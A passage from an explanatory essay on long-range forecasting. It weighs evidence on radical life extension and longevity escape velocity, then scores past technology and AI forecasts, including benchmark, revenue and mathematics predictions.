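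They also tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans demographers already know. The forecasts were off by 0.4 to 2.4 years on average, and some methods consistently gave forecasts that were too low. Errors of that size would account for 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. A slowdown is therefore very likely, but it may be milder than forecast.

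Bonnet and colleagues give the best evidence that progress hasn't stopped. They tracked 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Gains fell sharply in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, but the region with the highest kept improving by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The gain for women is about half the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found, and roughly a seventh of what escape velocity would need. This dispute matters a great deal to pension funds, but neither side's trend leads to radical life extension within a century.

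### Is there a maximum lifespan?

Average lifespans could keep rising towards a fixed maximum. Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in 2016 for a natural limit of about 115 years and treated Calment as an outlier. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, review the many objections to this argument and test the alternative that lifespan has no fixed limit but very few people live far past 110.

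They used the records of 1,119 people from 13 countries who had died at 110 or older. Within this group, the risk of death didn't seem to rise further with age. The chance of surviving each additional year was about 48%, so the chance of living another $x$ years after 110 is

$$e^{-0.733x}.$$

This formula gives a chance of about 1 in 6,600 of reaching 122. Pearce and Raftery combined it with projections of how many people will reach 110 to estimate the highest age at death between 2020 and 2100. They allowed for uncertainty in both the formula and the projections.

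| Age that someone reaches by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 134 | 0.8% |
| 140 | 0.01% |

The record rises slowly because doubling the number of people who reach 110 adds only $\ln 2/0.733\approx0.95$ years to the expected maximum. The same formula gives Caterham about a 2% chance of breaking the record.

The figures depend on accurate ages, which are hard to confirm. *Red zones* describes work by Saul Newman, who found that the number of recorded Americans over 110 fell by 80% once states introduced birth certificates. Pearce and Raftery used a database that checks ages carefully, though Newman's criticism extends to it. They also had very few cases beyond 115, so their evidence for constant risk is much weaker at the ages that matter most.

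Their forecast also assumes that no treatment changes the death rate after 110. Past progress alone gives little reason to expect such a change. Death rates in different populations converge at an age between 95 and 100, and *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) found that this age has hardly moved in three decades. Medicine has helped many more people reach old age, but it doesn't seem to have slowed ageing much.

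### Lists of damage

De Grey expects a break in the trend, based on a list of seven types of damage that build up in an ageing body: lost cells that the body doesn't replace, cancerous mutations, mutations in mitochondria (the parts of cells that supply energy), cells that should have died but haven't, stiffened tissue between cells, waste products inside cells, and waste products outside them. He argued in 2004 that repairing all seven looked feasible without further conceptual breakthroughs.

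Many biologists use a different list from de Grey's, the hallmarks of ageing, which includes chronic inflammation and the shortening of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. The hallmarks are processes that contribute to ageing, while de Grey's categories are kinds of damage to repair. Neither list has been proved complete, and neither gives a date for achieving radical life extension.

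Doctors have run human trials of treatments for several items, but only against particular diseases. Antibodies that clear amyloid, a waste product that collects between brain cells, modestly slow early Alzheimer's disease. A drug meant to clear old, non-dividing cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo in 2020. No trial has yet shown that a treatment aimed at ageing makes people live longer.

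The newest approach, cellular reprogramming, uses proteins that are active in embryos to return old cells to a younger state. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a man with glaucoma became the first person to receive such a therapy. The trial will include 12 patients, may last five years, and will test only the injection's safety. The company NewLimit plans to begin a trial of a liver treatment in 2027.

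If every type of damage can kill, repairing most of them may not help much. Efimov and colleagues modelled a body without any form of ageing except random mutations in its cells. The liver could last for thousands of years because it replaces its cells, but neurons and heart muscle cells mostly can't divide, so the median lifespan was between 146 and 194 years. That would still be radical life extension, but the mutations alone would remove about nine-tenths of the 1,759 years people could expect to live without ageing. The exact ages are uncertain because the model relies on rough estimates of how often a mutation kills a cell.

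The problems may also share a cause. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, the founding scientist of the biotechnology company Altos Labs, told Max that a single process, in which specialised cells turn into scar-forming ones, could explain all the hallmarks. If so, one treatment might replace many. But researchers still don't understand why reprogramming works in so many kinds of cell, and some suspect that other changes explain part of the effect.

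### The mouse experiment

In his most testable forecast, made in 2004, de Grey saw a high probability that within ten years researchers could treble the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life. He assumed funding of perhaps $100 million a year.

Researchers haven't reached the target in 22 years, though they probably never had that much money for it. The target has also become easier. According to *Progress at LEVF*, de Grey's present organisation, the LEV Foundation, aims to double the remaining lifespan instead. For mice that normally live 30 months, the 2004 target would have added 20 months, and the current one would add 12.

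LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes the first large attempt to rejuvenate mice by combining treatments. Researchers gave 1,000 mice, each about 19 months old, different combinations of four treatments: the drug rapamycin, a drug that targets senescent cells, a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, and stem cells from young donors. The last mouse died in February 2025. The full combination raised the average lifespan but didn't greatly extend the maximum, and the study missed its target of adding 12 months.

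Among females, rapamycin alone worked nearly as well as all four treatments together. Females that got everything except rapamycin did well for a year, then died off until their survival matched that of untreated mice. The foundation thinks the damage came back because the mice had received the repair treatments only once. That is plausible, but the foundation came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The proposed next study would test it with repeated doses, eight treatments and 2,000 mice, if the foundation can raise about $5 million.

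### Dated forecasts and a bet

Few forecasts about ageing have come due, and those that have are mostly about demographic trends or laboratory work.

| Forecaster | Forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Olshansky, 1990 | Gains in life expectancy will slow early in the 21st century | Broadly right |
| Vaupel, 2004 | Record life expectancy could reach 100 in 60 years | Behind schedule |
| De Grey, 2004 | Trebled remaining lifespan in mice within ten years, if well funded | Not achieved |
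| De Grey, 2004 | Effective human rejuvenation at least 25 years away, perhaps 100 | Right so far |
| Belmonte, about 2016 | Ten years until a human trial of reprogramming | Right |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of bringing ageing under medical control by 2036 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | Escape velocity by 2032 | Open |

Belmonte forecast the next step of a research programme already under way, which is much easier to date than the end of one. De Grey's 2021 estimate comes from SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*. In an earlier interview, Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity in 20–25 years but admitted that nobody has "the faintest idea how long it's going to take".

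Ageing research doesn't seem to have a large, repeated expert survey like ESPAI, so the nearest thing to a collective forecast comes from Metaculus. In October 2025, 142 forecasters gave a median of May 2054 for *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), which requires a sustained rise in life expectancy of at least one year per year. The median had been September 2050 about a month earlier and May 2060 in December 2024. The December 2024 distribution was very wide, with a quarter of the probability before June 2039 and a quarter after 2189, including 17% after 2499.

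The forecasters' answers also seem inconsistent. Another Metaculus question is about when lifespans will increase by more than 0.75 years per year. That sounds easier to reach than a full year per year, but the median forecast was eight years later, in June 2062. The detailed rules may differ, and only 72 people answered, but a later date for what sounds like the easier goal suggests that neither median deserves much confidence.

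The best-known bet on longevity began in 2000, when the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive and Olshansky disagreed. Each put $150 into a fund that will go to the winner or the winner's descendants in 2150, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (2016). Austad wins only if somebody reaches 150 with a sound mind. The Scientist's *Wanna Bet?* mentions an expected payout of $500 million, which would require a return of about 10% a year if nobody added to the fund.

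By Pearce and Raftery's formula, a 110-year-old has about one chance in five trillion of reaching 150, so Austad's prediction depends on a treatment that changes how people age. In Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?*, he and Olshansky both say they are optimistic about slowing ageing, and Olshansky expects it "in our lifetime". They disagree mostly about how large the effect will be, which a date for the first successful drug wouldn't settle.

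### Why outcomes take so long

Someone who develops a treatment for ageing has to wait for people to age before learning how it affects their lifespan. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* predicts that this will take at least 10 to 20 years after a new combination of therapies becomes available.

Even a modest effect would need a large trial. Suppose that a drug cuts the death rate by 20%, which adds about two years of life if risk rises 10% with each year of age. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, a trial with two equal groups needs about

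$$\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.8)^2}\approx630$$

deaths. If the participants are about 70 and have a 2% risk of dying each year, the researchers must follow more than 7,000 of them for five years. The trial would still not show whether the benefit lasts for decades.

A reliable biomarker of ageing would predict how much longer someone will live and would respond to treatment. It could shorten the wait for trial results from years to months. Efimov and colleagues note that large projects are still looking for one. A treatment might improve a blood test result without extending life, so researchers need long trials of at least a few treatments to check whether a biomarker is reliable.

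### Questions that resolve sooner

The LEV Foundation's mouse target makes one of the clearest prerequisite questions because it specifies the strain, the age at treatment and the size of the effect, and a study takes only about two years. Success would show that late treatment can greatly extend a mammal's life. It would be weaker evidence about people, who already live far longer than mice and may benefit less from the same repairs. De Grey made a similar argument about drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet, which he expected to extend human lives by a much smaller percentage than mouse lives.

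Other useful questions include whether regulators will approve a drug for slowing ageing itself, whether they will accept a biomarker as evidence for such a drug, and whether reprogramming will restore sight in the glaucoma trial without causing cancer. Approval would show that a treatment works well enough to prescribe, but the treatment could add only a year or two of life. Metaculus forecasters seem to recognise the difference, as 69 of them gave a median probability of 43% on the question *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?*

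De Grey argues for a higher figure on the grounds that the first therapies only have to keep people alive until better ones exist. If the first therapies lengthen healthy life by 30%, recipients gain about 20 years in which researchers can improve on them. This works only if each new generation of treatments arrives before the previous one stops being enough, and repairs the kinds of damage that earlier treatments left unrepaired.

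### Could AI compress the schedule?

Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to make these long forecasts obsolete. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and that human lifespan might double to about 150. Ray Kurzweil also expects AI to bring escape velocity by 2032, according to *AI generates youth* (2026). On Metaculus, 88 forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension will be widely available five years after AGI.

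If AI made progress against death rates ten times as fast, Oeppen and Vaupel's trend would become two and a half years per year, well above escape velocity. But a century of the trend at its historical pace adds only 25 years, which would raise Japanese women's life expectancy from 87 to 112. Reaching 150 would require a new kind of progress as well as faster progress of the existing kind. Kurzweil's starting point, that medical progress already gives people back about five months per year, is also generous. The long-run trend is three months, and women in Europe's leading region have recently gained about half that.

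Clinical trials limit how much research can speed up. If a treatment needs five years of laboratory work and ten years of trials, making the laboratory work ten times as fast cuts the total only from 15 years to 10.5. AI could shorten the trials somewhat by choosing better candidate treatments, so that fewer fail, and by finding biomarkers that regulators trust. But it can't make patients age faster, so a trial that follows them from age 70 to 80 would still take ten years.

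Researchers who already use AI disagree about when radical life extension will arrive, but none of those Max interviewed expected it soon. Belmonte says AI is speeding up the work enormously, but guesses that reversing any hallmark of ageing in people may still take 30 years. David Sinclair, who helped develop the glaucoma treatment, hopes for widely available medicines that reverse some aspects of ageing within 20 years. In 2004 he hoped for five extra years of life and ridiculed much larger gains.

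Slow trials don't rule out escape velocity, since people could take each new treatment before anyone knew its full effect on lifespan. The trials mostly delay the first treatments and the evidence about them. If AI able to run biological research arrived in 2030 and found a good treatment at once, ten years of trials would bring it to patients in about 2040, and no one would know how many years of life it added until the 2050s.

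## How past forecasts turned out

Many older forecasts about other technologies can now be checked, as can many short-range AI forecasts made between 2022 and 2025, though it is too early to check forecasts of AGI by 2050. The older forecasts were often too optimistic, while most of the recent ones underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Technology forecasts over decades

In 2012, Mullins published the most thorough retrospective study of technology forecasts that Muehlhauser had seen by 2016. Mullins found that extending measured trends usually gave more accurate forecasts than any other method, including expert judgment.

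A list from 1967 supports the same conclusion. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had been right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. For computing, Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend, because the price of computing power had fallen at a steady rate for decades.

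Neither result proves that extending a trend will predict the arrival of AGI better than expert judgment. People extend trends where they have good data, and those questions are usually easier. Someone forecasting the price of memory chips has a long record to work from, while someone forecasting the first rejuvenation treatment has to rely on judgment. Any difference in their accuracy would therefore partly reflect how hard their questions were.

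Vague wording makes old forecasts hard to score. One item on Kahn and Wiener's list combined a substantial increase in life expectancy with postponed ageing and limited rejuvenation. Life expectancy rose, but rejuvenation has not been achieved, so a judge has to decide how much of the forecast to count as correct. The list's phrase "very likely" is also ambiguous. If it meant 90%, getting half of the items right was a poor result, but if it meant 60%, it was a fairly good one. Collected forecasts are also a biased sample, because a book by well-known futurists is much easier to find 35 years later than a cautious memo.

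Philip Tetlock and his colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities of clearly defined political events. In 2023 they scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help with some forecasts decades ahead, but both of these subjects have a history of earlier cases, which AGI lacks.

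### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, and converted each of the 95 that gave a timeline into a single median date. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The study found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

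Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody had shown any special skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. If people always say "twenty years", the predicted date gets a year later every year, and their answers contain no information about AI.

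Later work gives some reasons to doubt that the habit is so general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of published predictions charted by Katja Grace came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit circle probably influence each other, so 95 predictions may represent far fewer independent opinions. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish a date than those who expect it in two centuries.

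Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach people who would never have published a date. In the earliest, from 1973, almost all the computer scientists expected human-level AI to take at least 20 years, with answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. In ESPAI, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by more than half between 2016 and 2024. A fixed habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain that fall, although the latest answer, 18 years, is close to twenty.

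Muehlhauser suspects that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose something between 10 and 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident. This would explain why so many forecasts fall in that range, but they could still be right. Someone who gave the usual answer of 15 to 25 years in 2012 expected AI between 2027 and 2037, and Metaculus's current median for its "general AI system" is 2030.

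### Solving a famous mathematics problem

The largest recent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI researchers in ESPAI's December 2024 round gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

OpenAI's result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could develop an infinite speed in a finite time. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents found that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at around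 $10 million.

In the 2023 round of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Metz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that OpenAI's researchers contributed by passing key ideas between teams of agents. Humans still supply the initial strategies for such work, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A strict judge could therefore say that neither proof meets the survey's condition.

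The forecast looks even worse because the survey counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". An AI company that can solve a Millennium problem with a little human coordination could probably do without the coordination within a year, or find an easier problem on the list. Even if this took several years, the median forecast would still be more than two decades too late.

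Other forecasters expected the breakthrough sooner than the surveyed researchers did, but not this soon.

| Forecaster | What AI had to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in ESPAI, December 2024 | Solve a famous open problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially help | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Solve one independently and publish in a peer-reviewed journal | 50% by December 2035 |
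| Todd | Solve a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |

The LEAP figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the 2035 date from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving about 81% and another quarter only 30%. But even the higher figure implied little chance of success by 2026. If the yearly chance stays constant for 15 years, 81% by 2040 is about 10% a year, 60% is 6% and 30% is just over 2%. Most panellists probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make their implied figure for the first year even lower.

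Many of the panellists who gave low figures reasoned from base rates, pointing out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. That is a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year for each problem, the same as for the conjectures on Wikipedia. With six problems left, the chance that somebody would solve at least one within 15 years was

$$1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{6\times15/25}\approx43\%.$$

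A forecaster who gave AI a 30% chance of solving one, or helping to solve one, was therefore close to this base rate. But the base rate measured only how fast human mathematicians had worked.

The ESPAI answers were also inconsistent, even before AI produced a proof. HLMI covers every task, including hard mathematics, yet researchers predicted HLMI in 2042 and a solution to the mathematics problem 12 years later, so at least one date had to be wrong. The proof showed that the mathematics date was wrong, but the HLMI date remains untested.

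Hardly anyone got this right. The main exception Todd gives is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Benchmarks and revenue

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months, including forecasts he had made as a member of LEAP. Almost all the misses were in the same direction. FrontierMath, in the table below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

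| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
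| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist underestimated the results by even more. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the general public, but they also expected slower progress than actually occurred.

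Scoring forecasts early can make even accurate ones seem to put events too late. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives each of twenty events a 5% chance every year, so that each has a median wait of about 14 years. After one year, one event will have happened on average, some 13 years before its median, and none can have happened late. Anyone who looks only at the settled forecasts will conclude that the forecaster expected events far too late. The mathematics forecasts for 2035 and 2054 have this problem, since only an early success could have settled them by now. The forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't, because their deadlines have passed or are a few weeks away.

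Another group forecast the benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. Most had worked in AI for a fairly short time, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
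| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3 raised three of the starting scores while people were still answering, including FrontierMath's to 24%.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. On FrontierMath, the forecasters were right about the score at the end of 2025, whereas Todd later predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. So it was possible to foresee the speed of progress on benchmarks. The forecasters had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else.

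The survey respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure caused part of the error. Even with the correct figure, the growth rates many respondents used would have given at most about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

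The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its systems. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but these forecasts were not as accurate as the same people's forecasts about benchmarks.

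AI researchers may also have forecast AI progress better in 2016 than in 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 researchers in the 2016 ESPAI survey with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. By 2023, researchers had moved most of the 2016 dates for when AI would do particular tasks to later years, just as AI was starting to improve much faster.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

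The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed catastrophic risks for four months. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their final forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For one question, superforecasters and experts estimated when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to a report Hadshar wrote with the Institute. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, so they gave about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035. The two groups disagreed on most subjects, and most strongly on AI.

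The Institute scored some of the short-range questions in 2025. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. That year, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The two groups' Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the AI experts to the results that AI achieved on several benchmarks.

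Superforecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI by mid-century have roughly doubled in under four years. In the tournament, their median forecast was a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the answers of LEAP's superforecasters implied about a 40% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2047 that AGI exists. The comparison is loose because the judges and the forecasters differ.

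The tournament also shows that forecasters can expect impressive test results from AI without expecting rapid economic change. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Yet the median superforecaster on the AI question expected a system to pass all four tests a decade before then. A superforecaster who holds both views could see AI pass every test decades early and still find little reason to expect explosive economic growth.

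### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* is unusually detailed, which makes it easy to check. In February 2026 its writers estimated that progress was running at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer, and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Todd gives a later figure of 70–90%, based on their August update. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take three years at two-thirds of the pace and about 27 months at 90%.

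Todd considers this one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was much smaller than that of most other forecasts, which were too slow. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

A scenario that matches events well for 18 months may still fail later, because the early part mostly continues existing trends. The dramatic part of *AI 2027* begins when AI takes over AI research. The authors moved their dates earlier again after METR's investigation at Anthropic, so their view of 2027 didn't depend only on how well their 2025 predictions scored.

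The leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too early. Todd suggests correcting for this, since what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. In 2025 LEAP's organisers noted that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings about superintelligence. At least on the questions that have resolved so far, progress has been closer to what the leaders expected than to what most of the panel expected.

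By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Company leaders made three of the four wrong predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

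Some of these forecasts missed by much more than others. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Observer reports. Amodei's forecast was thus only months early for Anthropic, as Todd's rule would predict, though this doesn't show that it came true at other companies. AI agents have spread less evenly. They improved enormously at coding and research in 2025, but a checkout tool that OpenAI tried with the retailer Walmart gave disappointing results. Musk's forecast was much further off. Todd's rule seems to work better for software than for claims about all human abilities. Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, especially as the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest ones.

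### Radiologists, cars and the economy

The Ledger's other miss is a well-known forecast about AI and jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Researchers expect the number to keep growing and the shortage of radiologists to continue.

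The Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as wrong because AI hasn't displaced radiologists. His prediction was closer to a claim about when AI would become better than a radiologist at reading a particular kind of scan, and the Ledger's reason doesn't tell us when that happened. Forecasters can correctly predict when AI will gain an ability and still be badly wrong about its effect on a job. Hinton's advice failed because it assumed that a hospital would stop needing a radiologist once a program could read scans.

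Forecasts about driverless cars have a similar record. Nearly all those that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected had proved too early. They were arguing that AGI is far away, so they had some reason to notice failures, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided list. Robotaxis now carry passengers but still run into problems that few forecasters would have listed. For example, Observer reports that Waymo is paying delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open.

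Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A possible exception is unemployment among recent American college graduates, which was 5.7% in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Observer links this to AI's skill at entry-level work, but the gap alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

This success is weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, because most people who expected it early made the same forecast. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. A normal economy in 2026 is consistent with both Todd's view and the view that AGI is 40 years away. It is evidence against the few forecasters who expected mass unemployment by now.

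### How much ten misses are worth

Ten forecasts that all turn out too low are weaker evidence of a serious bias if the questions are related. An unbiased forecaster is as likely to be too low as too high on each question. All ten forecasts would then be too low only once in 1,024 tries if the questions were independent, but half the time if they all depended on the same underlying cause.

Real questions fall between these extremes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts contain about as much information about the forecaster's average error as

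$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.8$, twenty forecasts are worth 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.25. With $\rho=0.3$, twenty are worth three.

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI forecasts, but it is probably high for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise with scores on tests of coding and research, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. One new training method can therefore raise many scores at once and make dozens of forecasts too low. Todd traces many of the errors to one unknown in early 2025, which was whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

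Revenue is a partly separate measure of progress because it depends on what customers will pay for, and a system trained to do well on exams could still disappoint them. Forecasters underestimated revenue, including the optimistic group that predicted the benchmark results correctly. This makes it harder to dismiss the fast progress as companies training their systems to pass tests.

### From a benchmark to the final goal

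An error in a benchmark forecast changes the expected date of AGI only if the benchmark measures progress on something that is delaying AGI. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to take about five years to nearly solve FrontierMath, and it took about one. Suppose another forecaster had expected AGI in 20 years. If all the remaining work goes five times as fast as expected, as it did for FrontierMath, the wait falls to four years. If only half of the work speeds up this much and the other half goes at the expected pace, the wait is $2+10=12$ years. If something else entirely is delaying AGI, such as the need for better robots or for AI that can learn on the job, the wait is still 20 years.

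Much of the disagreement about AGI concerns this choice, and benchmark scores can't settle it. Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about how far away AGI is. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

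For some targets, measurements of AI research itself are more relevant than benchmark scores. Faster research is supposed to lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so the AI Futures Model's underestimate of how much research would speed up by November 2026 is a better reason to expect a SAR sooner than any FrontierMath score. It is a weaker reason to expect HLMI sooner, because HLMI also requires physical skill.
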